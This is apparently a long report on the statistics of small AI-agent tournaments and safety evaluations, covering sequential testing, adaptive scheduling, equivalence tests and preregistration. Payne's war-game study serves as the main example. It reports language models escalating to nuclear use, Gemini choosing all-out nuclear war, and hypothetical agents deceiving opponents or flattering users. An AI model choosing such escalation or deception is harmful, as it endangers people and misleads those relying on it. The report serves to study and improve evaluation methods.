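With no maximum number of games, the researcher is certain to find a significant result eventually. Adding a few more games to a promising series has the same effect, even if the researcher checks the results only twice.

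A researcher can stop a series early without raising the error rate if the remaining games cannot change the verdict. In a 20-game series, an agent needs 15 wins for a significant result. The series can therefore end as soon as one agent has 15 wins, or as soon as both have six, because neither can then reach 15. The error rate stays at 4.1 percent, and a series between evenly matched agents lasts about 15 games on average.

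### The sequential test that chess programmers use

Developers of chess programs often want to know whether a small change has made a program stronger. They play the new version against the old one and apply the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which lets them check the results after every game. According to the guide *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, they choose two hypotheses about the Elo gap, such as 0 and 5 points, and the acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives.

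If the two hypotheses correspond to win rates p₀ and p₁, and there are no draws, each game changes a running total:

- a win adds ln(p₁/p₀)
- a loss adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

The total is the logarithm of how many times more probable the results are under the second hypothesis than under the first. With 5 percent error rates, the test accepts the second hypothesis when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and the first when it falls to −2.94. Play continues while the total is between these limits.

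For a choice between win rates of 50 and 60 percent, a win adds 0.18 to the log-likelihood ratio and a loss subtracts 0.22. If either hypothesis is true, the sequential test takes about 130 games on average, compared with about 265 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates. If the true win rate is 55 percent, midway between the hypotheses, the sequential test takes about 210 games on average, and an individual run can last well over 265 games.

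The guide gives an example with hypotheses of 0 and 5 Elo points. The test accepted the improvement after 4,186 games, of which the new version won 1,197, lost 1,030 and drew 1,959. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would have needed roughly 21,000 games. The difference was so large because the change was apparently worth more than 5 points. The results suggest a gain of about 14 points, but the guide warns against trusting this estimate. A test that stops when one side is far enough ahead tends to stop when that side has been lucky, so the estimate is likely to be too high.

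Chess developers play each opening twice with colours swapped. Each pair of games has five possible scores, from 0 to 2 points in half-point steps. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* reports that analysing these scores saves substantial resources compared with counting single wins, draws and losses. In its example, this reduces the variance by only 3 percent, but the reduction is larger when the openings favour one colour more strongly. Stockfish's test replaces unknown quantities, such as the draw rate, with their most likely values given the results so far.

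The number of games a sequential test needs depends heavily on the hypotheses chosen. A post in the forum thread *SPRT questions* describes a Stockfish test that was still undecided after 233,707 games. The new version led by only about 1 Elo point, which was too much to rule out quickly but too little to confirm. Another test, with limits meant for tiny improvements, compared two versions of the chess program Komodo, one of which searched slightly deeper. It stopped only after 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws, although the stronger version had been obvious long before. In *sprt and margin of error*, Linscott replied that someone expecting a gain of 60 or 70 points would probably choose different settings. A small tournament between AI agents should also use settings meant for large gaps, because it can't play enough games to detect gaps of 5 points.

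### Tests that remain valid at any time

An anytime-valid test lets the researcher stop whenever they like, for any reason, without exceeding the stated false-positive rate. A simple version for two agents compares how probable the record is under two assumptions: that the agents are even, and that every win rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. After x wins in n games, the ratio is

2ⁿ / [(n + 1) × C(n, x)]

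where C(n, x) is the number of orders in which x wins can occur. If the agents are even, this ratio behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. Such a gambler has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The researcher can therefore check the ratio after every game and declare a winner if it ever reaches 20, with at most a 5 percent chance of a false positive.

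This freedom requires stronger evidence.

| Games played | Weakest significant record, fixed-length test | Weakest significant record, anytime-valid test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6–0 | none |
| 8 | 8–0 | 8–0 |
| 12 | 10–2 | 11–1 |
| 20 | 15–5 | 17–3 |

The fixed-length test is better if the budget is 20 games and the researcher will certainly play them all. The anytime-valid test is better if the budget might change, games might fail, or several people are watching the results as they arrive.

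### AnyRank

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea from two competitors to many. It ranks robot policies, the programs that control a robot's movements. Each trial on real hardware takes time and labour, so AnyRank chooses which policy to try next and can give a ranking at any point. It also limits the probability of even one wrong ordering, to 10 percent in most of the experiments.

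Before the first trial, AnyRank divides that 10 percent among all the pairwise comparisons. Each comparison has an anytime-valid p-value that changes as results come in. When a p-value falls below its comparison's share, AnyRank treats the pair as settled and passes the share to the remaining comparisons, which makes them easier to settle. With equal starting shares and all the data collected in advance, this is Holm's method. AnyRank picks the next policy to test at random, but favours policies that need more trials to settle a comparison with a large share.

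The user can also supply a guess about the ranking, perhaps from a simulator, to set the starting shares. A bad guess does not raise the error rate, because the shares are fixed before any real trials. Even a good guess helps only a little, and in a towel-folding task, an accurate simulator reduced the number of trials from 204 to 195.

For four policies from RoboArena, a public robotics benchmark, AnyRank settled every comparison with about half as many trials as a sequential version of the Bonferroni correction. In simulations with ten policies and up to 5,000 trials of each, AnyRank settled all 45 comparisons after 3,259 trials, while Bonferroni took 5,191. With twenty policies and up to 500 trials of each, both methods used about 9,100 trials, but AnyRank settled 182 of the 190 comparisons and Bonferroni settled 175.

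The result is often a partial ranking. After 5,106 trials of seven RoboArena policies, AnyRank placed two policies sixth and seventh but could not separate the other five. Four versions of the Bradley–Terry model ranked all seven, but each version's order changed between 2,450 and 5,106 trials. In the four-policy comparison, two of those versions ranked the policy PG-Diff first, although AnyRank later found with 90 percent confidence that another policy was better.

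Badithela and colleagues count this as a Bradley–Terry error, but the two methods measured slightly different things. AnyRank compared how much of each task the policies completed on average, while those Bradley–Terry models used people's preferences between pairs of attempts. The changes in order are better evidence that the data did not support a full ranking.

AnyRank assumes that trials are independent and that every policy gets a score on the same scale. Games between the agents being ranked do not directly meet these assumptions, because an agent's score depends on its opponent. It would fit a design in which every agent plays the same fixed panel of opponents.

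### 147,015 games in the Kaggle Game Arena

The largest test of adaptive scheduling for AI agents is the November 2026 study by Plomecka and colleagues. It covers 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and ten kinds of game, including chess, poker, bargaining and a team word game. The models played 147,015 games, which cost about $1.44 million. Playing every scheduled pair up to its limit would have taken 384,200 games and cost about $3.81 million, so the scheduler cut the number of games by 61.7 percent.

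The scheduler starts with a target T for each pair of models in each seat order. T is 20 for most kinds of game, 40 for Four in a Row and bargaining, and 100 for poker, and seat-swapped games share a random seed. About every four minutes, the software fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results for that kind of game. It divides the gap between two models by the gap's standard error and converts the result into a confidence q that the order is right. The new target is

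T × (1 − x³), where x = (q − 0.95)/0.05

When the confidence q is 0.95 or less, x is zero and the target stays at its full value. A target of 100 games falls to 78 at q = 0.98 and to 48 at q = 0.99, and it rises again if later results lower q. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other used 95.6 percent of their allowance, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5 percent.

| Kind of game | Limit per pair | Games played | Games saved | Cost |
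|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 40 | 8,838 | 68.9% | $73,000 |
| Four in a Row | 80 | 15,256 | 72.7% | $55,000 |
| Bargaining | 80 | 28,326 | 50.5% | $16,000 |
| Poker | 200 | 29,932 | 60.4% | $1,042,000 |
| All ten kinds | – | 147,015 | 61.7% | $1,438,000 |

Each poker game had 100 hands and cost about $35, compared with 56 cents for a bargaining game. Poker made up a fifth of the games but 72.5 percent of the spending. The scheduler works on each kind of game separately, so it can't move money from poker to a cheaper game that might be more informative.

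The overall saving is slightly too high because the software counted each game in the two team contests as four results, which overstated the certainty of its estimates for those contests. The other eight kinds of game, which did not have this problem, had a saving of 61.9 percent. If the team contests had saved nothing, the overall saving would be 53.3 percent.

The scheduler also checks the results repeatedly without correcting for it, which is a form of optional stopping. Plomecka and colleagues describe q as a scheduling signal, not a calibrated probability. In their simulations, only 0.13 percent of the pairs with q above 0.95 were in the wrong order. This is only partly reassuring, because the simulated results followed the same Bradley–Terry model that the scheduler assumes.

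To test the scheduler on real results, the researchers used an earlier chess tournament in which each pair of 18 models had played 40 games, for a total of 6,120. They replayed the tournament 200 times, shuffling the order of each pair's games and giving the scheduler only the results of the games it scheduled. It scheduled 1,462 games on average, 76.1 percent fewer than in the original tournament.

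| Agreement with the full tournament | Scheduler | Same number of games, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| Pairs within 40 Elo points in the same order | 75.2% | 61.1% |
| Same five models on top | 100% of replays | 54.5% of replays |
| Typical error in ratings | 36.2 points | 34.1 points |

The scheduler was better at ordering the models but no better at estimating the gaps between them or finding the winner. It put the full tournament's runner-up first in 77.5 percent of replays, compared with 47 percent when games were spread evenly. But the full tournament separated its top two by only 6.7 points, with an interval from −62 to 67, so which of them finished first was close to chance. Confirming a lead that small would take about 21,000 games without draws. The replays covered only one kind of game.

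Adaptive scheduling can also shift ratings. In another simulation, the researchers removed each model and put it back as if it were new. The three strongest models ended 61 to 71 points below their original overall ratings. The scheduler had given them more games against closely matched opponents and fewer easy wins, and a single rating can't match results that differ so much between kinds of game. Simulating more games with the same mix would not have removed the gap. If a scheduler chooses the games, the analysis should therefore set the weights of opponents and kinds of game separately.

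Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their targets and reduction rule are "operational heuristics rather than outputs of a formal optimal-design or power calculation". The saving is therefore measured against limits that the organisers chose for practical reasons. Without draws, 40 direct games have 80 percent power only when the favourite wins about 72 percent of the time, a lead of about 165 Elo points. The overall leaderboard does much better because it combines results across opponents and kinds of game. It separates 691 of the 741 pairs of models, but only 11 of the 38 pairs that are adjacent in the ranking.

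### Planning with 20 or 200 games

A laboratory with a small budget gains less from adaptive scheduling than the Game Arena does. In the simulations, the saving fell from 76 percent with 50 models to 62 percent with ten, because each model had fewer shared opponents to provide indirect evidence. The scheduler also had no clear advantage until it had used about 15 percent of the full budget. With three agents and six games per pair, it would have almost no data to guide its choice of games.

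Reducing the number of agents helps much more. The table shows the number of games per pair in a balanced round robin and the smallest true win rate detectable from those games with 80 percent power.

| Agents | 20 games in total | 200 games in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 per pair, 80% | 200 per pair, 60% |
| 3 | 6 per pair, 96% | 66 per pair, 68% |
| 5 | 2 per pair, none | 20 per pair, 80% |
| 10 | fewer than 1 per pair, none | 4 per pair, none |

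If a single scale fits the results, a Bradley–Terry rating can compare two agents more precisely than their direct games alone. But with 200 games spread over ten similar agents, the gap between any two ratings is only about as precise as an estimate from 22 direct games. A laboratory that mainly wants to know whether its new agent beats the old one should leave out the other eight.

Mirrored games are usually worth using at any budget. Recording a graded outcome, such as the final margin, can also make each game more informative than recording only a win or loss. If margins follow a normal curve and the better agent wins 60 percent of the time, a test of the average margin needs about 122 games for 80 percent power, compared with 194 for a test of the win rate. However, the average margin is a different estimand from the win rate, and an agent that wins narrowly but loses heavily could have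 the higher win rate and the lower average margin. The margin also adds little when games end in a knockout, as most of Payne's did. The researcher should choose the measure before the first game, since trying several would bring back the problem of multiple comparisons.

The remaining decision is which games to play. The apparent effect of deadlines on Claude's series with GPT-5.2 rested on three games in each condition, too few for any result to be significant. If all 18 games between different models had been played by this pair, nine in each condition, the study would have had a 63 percent chance of detecting a drop in Claude's win rate from 80 to 20 percent, but it would have shown nothing about Gemini.

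## What can a safety evaluation claim from a small tournament?

Twenty games can establish some claims about an agent's safety but are far too few for others. The table shows which of seven common claims a tournament of that size can support. It assumes independent games and, for comparisons, ten games per agent or per condition.

| Claim | What 20 games can support | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|
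| The behaviour can occur | A firm yes, from one well-documented case | "Agent A did this at least once in this setting" |
| It occurs at about this rate | A rough rate, often uncertain by 20 points each way | "A did this in 10 of 20 games (95% interval 27–73%)" |
| Agent A does it more than agent B | Only a very large gap | "A did this in 8 of 10 games and B in 2 of 10 (p = 0.02)" |
| The order of the agents is this | Rarely more than a gap between the best and the worst | "A won the most games, but any of the three could be strongest" |
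| A condition changes it | Only a very large change, and its cause only if nothing else differed | "A did this more often in the games with a deadline" |
| It does not occur | An upper limit on the rate | "A never did this in 20 games, which is compatible with rates up to 17%" |
| Two agents do not differ | Almost nothing | "These games could not separate A from B" |

For the third claim, even 8 of 10 against 3 of 10 is not quite significant (p = 0.07).

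### Possibility and absence

One case is enough to show that a behaviour is possible. In Payne's first-strike scenario, Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out strategic nuclear war on the fourth turn of a game against GPT-5.2. Its stated reason was that the window for pre-emptive action was closing. GPT-5.2's two strategic attacks don't show that it can make the same choice, because accidents in the simulation caused both. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* incorrectly reported that no model had voluntarily escalated to all-out nuclear war.

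To document such a case, a researcher needs to publish the exact prompt, the model version and the action the agent chose, and to check that a software fault did not cause the action. Payne's scenario, for example, told Gemini that success required decisive nuclear action, so the case does not show that Gemini would choose strategic war without such encouragement. The researcher also needs to report the number of attempts. If a behaviour appeared under only one of 500 prompts, it is possible, but a reader who sees only that transcript will probably think it is common.

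The absence of a behaviour is much harder to establish than its presence, because a behaviour can be real and still not appear. A claim of absence therefore needs a detectable rate, the lowest rate at which at least one case would very probably have appeared in the study. Twenty games have a 95 percent chance of revealing a behaviour that occurs in 14 percent of games, a 64 percent chance if it occurs in 5 percent, and an 18 percent chance if it occurs in 1 percent.

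The same caution applies to behaviour that appeared only once. In the essay that accompanied the study, Payne called strategic nuclear bombing "vanishingly rare". One deliberate case in 21 games gives an exact 95 percent confidence interval of 0.1 to 24 percent, so the result is consistent with both a very rare choice and one that these models make in a fifth of games.

### "No difference" and "no worse than"

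A small tournament that finds no significant difference between two agents does not show that they are equally safe. Researchers often report such results, and readers take them as evidence of equal safety. Suppose one agent deceives its opponent in 20 percent of games and another in 50 percent. If each plays ten games, Fisher's test will give a non-significant result 87 percent of the time. A developer who wanted a reassuring result could make one more likely by playing fewer games.

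An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. Before the first game, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), then tries to reject two hypotheses:

- agent A's rate is higher than agent B's by at least the margin
- agent A's rate is lower than agent B's by at least the margin

If the data reject both one-sided null hypotheses at the 5 percent level, the researcher can call the agents equivalent within the chosen margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each test uses one 5 percent tail.

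A non-inferiority test needs only the first of these rejections. It suits the claim that a new agent is no worse than an old one, which allows for the new agent being better. Suppose the old agent deceives in 60 of 300 games and the new one in 54 of 300. The new agent's rate is 2 points lower, with a 90 percent interval from 7.3 points lower to 3.3 points higher. With a 5-point margin, the developer can claim that the new agent is no worse, but not that the two are equivalent, because the new agent might be more than 5 points better.

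Both tests need many games. The next table gives the approximate number per agent for 80 percent power, assuming both agents have a true rate of 50 percent for the behaviour.

| Margin | Equivalent | No worse than |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 110 | 80 |
| 10 points | 430 | 310 |
| 5 points | 1,700 | 1,200 |
| 2 points | 10,700 | 7,700 |

If both agents show the behaviour in only 10 percent of games, the number of games needed falls by almost two thirds. Giving both agents the same tasks can reduce it further. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tested whether the software around a model changes its measured safety, preregistered a margin of 2 points for all its main comparisons. A study with automatically scored questions can aim for a margin that small, but a tournament of long games can't.

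Claude and GPT-5.2 split their six games 3–3, which Payne says, almost in passing, suggests "rough parity." This is an equivalence claim. The 90 percent Wilson interval for either model's win rate runs from 22 to 78 percent, so the record supports parity only if parity is defined broadly enough to include one model beating the other three times out of four.

A small tournament can also fail to establish either a difference or equivalence. Claude crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use in 12 of 14 games and GPT-5.2 in 9 of 14, a difference of 21 percentage points. If we treat these as separate samples, the 90 percent interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +48 points. The interval includes zero, so it doesn't establish a difference, and it includes gaps that anyone would consider important, so it doesn't establish equivalence either.

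### What "95 percent" meant

The best-known result of Payne's tournament is that 95 percent of the games (20 of 21) included tactical nuclear use. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. The exact 95 percent confidence interval is 76 to 99.9 percent. If the same models played many more games on the same schedule, most would very probably include tactical nuclear use too, so sampling error isn't the main weakness of this figure.

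The definition of nuclear use adds more uncertainty. Payne's threshold also counts threats of strategic strikes and actions that accidents escalated. Payne notes that a side threatened a strategic strike three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those threats came in three separate games, and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in any of them, the count would fall to 17 of 21, or 81 percent, before adjusting for accidents.

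Generalising beyond the simulator is harder still. The simulator gives territory to the side that escalates further, and some of its prompts encourage nuclear action. A claim about crisis scenarios of this kind rests on a sample of seven scenarios. All seven included at least one game that crossed the threshold, but the exact interval for the proportion of such scenarios starts at 59 percent. No interval accounts for changes in the rules, the prompts or the models.

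Two different results in the paper are 95 percent, which helped confuse the coverage. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games, and both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 percent. Signalling can be as little as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. At least one side signalled in every game.

The university's own release mixed these up, so a journalist could take three different claims from one page. The headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026), matches the figure for mutual signalling. The opening sentence changed signalling to "threatening nuclear strikes", and a quotation from Payne further down gave 95 percent as the share of games with tactical nuclear use.

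Press reports mostly chose the strongest claim. Futurism wrote that at least one tactical nuclear weapon went off in 95 percent of the games. Axios reported that all the models used tactical nuclear weapons repeatedly in nearly all simulations, although GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold in only 64 percent of its games. Live Science gave about 75 percent for tactical use and about half for strategic threats. Those figures are close to the average rates per model, 76 and 43 percent, so Live Science may have mistaken per-model rates for the share of games.

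New Scientist's article, excerpted in Slashdot's *AIs Can't Stop Recommending Nuclear Strikes In War Game Simulations*, began by describing AI models as willing to use nuclear weapons without the reservations that humans have. The tournament's 21 games can't support this comparison because no humans played in them, though other research may support it.

In 20 of the 21 games, no model deliberately chose an all-out nuclear attack. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that the same games could have supported a very different headline, "AI models avoid choosing all-out nuclear war in 95 percent of crises", which would have been just as accurate and just as incomplete. It adds that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or higher in at most 11 percent of its actions.

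Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, describe Payne's study as more careful in its caveats than most headlines about it. They argue that games between language models provide data about the models but very little about how human leaders would behave. They also offer a reason to expect the models to escalate, which is that public text contains little about backing down. They say published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. This explanation is plausible, but Payne's tournament did not test it.

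An evaluation report could accurately say, "In 20 of 21 games among three models in one simulator, at least one side reached the level that the study classed as nuclear use." This wording is less dramatic than the headlines, but it makes clear what happened and where.

### False alarms and false reassurance

A safety evaluation can treat a safe agent as dangerous or a dangerous agent as safe. The convention of a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power accepts a 20 percent chance of missing a real effect, four times the chance of a false positive. That makes sense for a journal trying to avoid publishing false discoveries, but it is a strange choice for someone deciding whether an agent is safe to use.

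*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which concerns studies of how much AI helps people cause harm, recommends the opposite priorities. It advises researchers to plan for at least 95 percent power to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, correct leniently for multiple comparisons, and report both raw and corrected p-values. Raising power from 80 to 95 percent takes about two thirds more games.

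The right threshold depends on how harmful it is to clear a dangerous agent or to flag a safe one, and on how common dangerous agents are. Suppose a dangerous agent misbehaves in 20 percent of games and a safe one in 2 percent, and each agent plays 20 games.

| Raise an alarm after | Safe agents that trigger it | Dangerous agents that escape it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bad game | 33% | 1% |
| 2 bad games | 6% | 7% |
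| 3 bad games | 0.7% | 21% |

An alarm is worthwhile when the probability that the agent is dangerous exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator should raise the alarm when the probability that the agent is dangerous exceeds 1/11, or 9 percent. Suppose half of all such agents are dangerous. After exactly one bad game, the probability is 17 percent, so the evaluator should raise the alarm. If only one agent in 20 is dangerous, the probability after one bad game is 1 percent, and the evaluator should wait for a second bad game, which would raise the probability to 12 percent.

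The harm from a false alarm depends on how the evaluator responds to it. If the evaluator only runs another hundred games, a false alarm does little harm, so one bad game should be enough to justify running them. Before publicly stating that a named model is dangerous, the evaluator should want much stronger evidence. A laboratory can therefore use a lenient threshold for further testing and a strict one for publication.

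False alarms do harm because they can turn people against useful systems. The forum critic, for example, imagines AI systems that could never start or escalate a nuclear crisis but could veto a human decision to escalate, and worries that exaggerated coverage will keep people from considering them. One can doubt that idea and still accept the general point. False reassurance is usually worse when the possible harm is large and hard to reverse, and it is harder to notice because an agent that passes a weak test attracts no further attention.

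### Should researchers publish small exploratory studies?

The best argument for publishing results from a small tournament is that they can come out quickly. New models soon replace the ones tested, and Payne told Axios that people already use such models to advise human strategists. Small studies also suggest hypotheses that others can test with few resources, in short controlled games like Chupilkin's.

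Some recommendations also need only modest evidence. The King's College London release concludes that testing a model in a single scenario may be insufficient. That conclusion requires only that a model can behave very differently in different settings, which Payne's results support well. The recommendation would be just as strong if the exact rates, the ranking and the effect of deadlines were all wrong.

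The argument against publishing is that the labels spread further and last longer than the evidence. Payne's names for the models' personalities, such as "Jekyll and Hyde" for GPT-5.2, are easy to remember but omit the model version and any uncertainty interval. Headlines attributed the behaviour to "AI" in general, which includes systems that did not exist when the games took place.

One such label is now the title of an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary attributes the study to King's College London "and other institutions" and says that the models chose to deploy nuclear weapons in 95 percent of scenarios. Despite the title, only one model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. The OECD states that the monitor's information does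 not represent its official views, but many readers will probably see only the title.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that early studies can set precedents for a field. Small studies therefore need careful wording and design, but they should still be published. Suppressing them would bias the evidence, because the striking ones would be the most likely to leak out. They should be labelled exploratory and should avoid personality labels until those labels have predicted behaviour in new games. The model versions and the number of games should appear in the same sentence as the main figure, because someone who reads only the abstract will miss a caveat near the end of a long paper.

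### Official and laboratory guidance

Government institutes have published much guidance on evaluations since the start of 2026, mostly about tests with fixed questions. In January, NIST, the US standards institute, released a draft on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as covering three stages: choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims. The guidance is voluntary, and the comment period closed on 31 March.

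In February, the same institute published a more technical report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, in which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to define precisely what they want to measure, choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. The recommended models can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. In one example, language models averaged roughly 83 percent on two tasks. Their repeated answers to the same question were more consistent on word problems about tables than on logic problems, but their scores varied more from question to question. A tournament organiser could use the same breakdown to decide whether to add new scenarios or replay old ones.

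The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU and Japan. In *Best Practice* (July 2026), it asks evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, use power analysis to judge whether a test has enough items, check automated scoring against human judgement, and record every change they make while refining a test, along with the reason for it and its effect on the results.

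This advice would improve most tournaments, but the document explicitly excludes three things that a tournament like Payne's requires: tests of agents, measurements of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. It refers readers to other protocols for tests of agents, but not for measurements of behaviour. The rules for reporting a disposition such as deception are therefore much less settled than those for reporting a score.

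The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has mostly published tools. It developed its hierarchical models because conventional analysis often falls short when samples are small and results come in nested groups. In 2026, it also released optstop, which continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it where estimates are precise or stable enough. Stopping on precision or stability is safer than stopping when one agent is significantly ahead, but an evaluator still has to report the stopping rule.

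Anthropic published Miller's recommendations on error bars, which suit large tests better than small tournaments. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* describes software that puts intervals and sizes of differences ahead of p-values, corrects for the number of pairwise comparisons, and sets a minimum sample size below which its results are not guaranteed. More evaluation software should set such a minimum, since most programs will calculate a p-value from three games without a warning.

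### Preregistration

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, the design and the planned analysis before collecting data. It is especially valuable in experiments on AI agents because a researcher can easily rerun an experiment with new prompts and report only the run that gave a significant result.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journals and conferences ask whether researchers shared their model and prompt specifications in advance and how many configurations they tested. Researchers who did not preregister should explain why, describe their whole search and present the results as exploratory. Payne's version labels suggest that the games with deadlines came later. A preregistration would show whether Payne planned that comparison before seeing how GPT-5.2 played without deadlines.

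*Safety Under Scaffolding* calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. It also reports a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in which GPT-5.2 scored highest with multiple-choice questions and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with open-ended ones. A preregistered plan should therefore specify the scoring method, because someone who could choose the format after seeing both results could choose the winner.

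Publishing a plan for testing dangerous abilities may help someone misuse them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that national institutes instead host registrations with restricted access and have independent experts review the methods before data collection begins.

Even when its statistics are imperfect, a report can help readers judge its claims by disclosing the flaws and checking whether they change the results. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested whether models that are safe in conversation are also safe when they use tools. Sixteen of its 18 planned comparisons remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. The researchers labelled all later analyses exploratory and acknowledged that repeated runs were not independent, which made their standard errors too small. They then repeated the analysis 100 times, each time using one randomly chosen run per configuration. Thirteen of the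 16 results held up every time, so readers can see which findings are solid and which three are doubtful.

### A reporting list for small tournaments

The following list fits on one page. The last column applies it to Payne's 95 percent figure.

| Item | What to report | For the 95 percent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | The exact quantity, with the agents, opponents, rules and scenarios it covers | The chance that either side reaches 450 or more, for three models and seven scenarios |
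| Unit | What counts as one observation, and how many there are | One game, 21 in total |
| Full results | Every game, with agents, seats, scenario, seed and outcome | The highest action each side chose, and the highest that took effect |
| Exclusions | Every game left out, and why | The early first-strike games without an enforced deadline |
| Intervals | The method, the level and any allowance for clusters | Exact 95% interval of 76–99.9%, if games are independent |
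| Comparisons | All measures, subgroups and prompt versions tried | One of four nuclear thresholds |
| Stopping rule | The planned number of games, or the rule for ending early | Whether 21 was the plan from the start |
| Preregistration | A link to the plan and a list of departures from it, or the word "exploratory" | Exploratory, unless a dated plan exists |
| Logs | Prompts, model versions, settings, transcripts, errors and code | Payne put the code and full results online |
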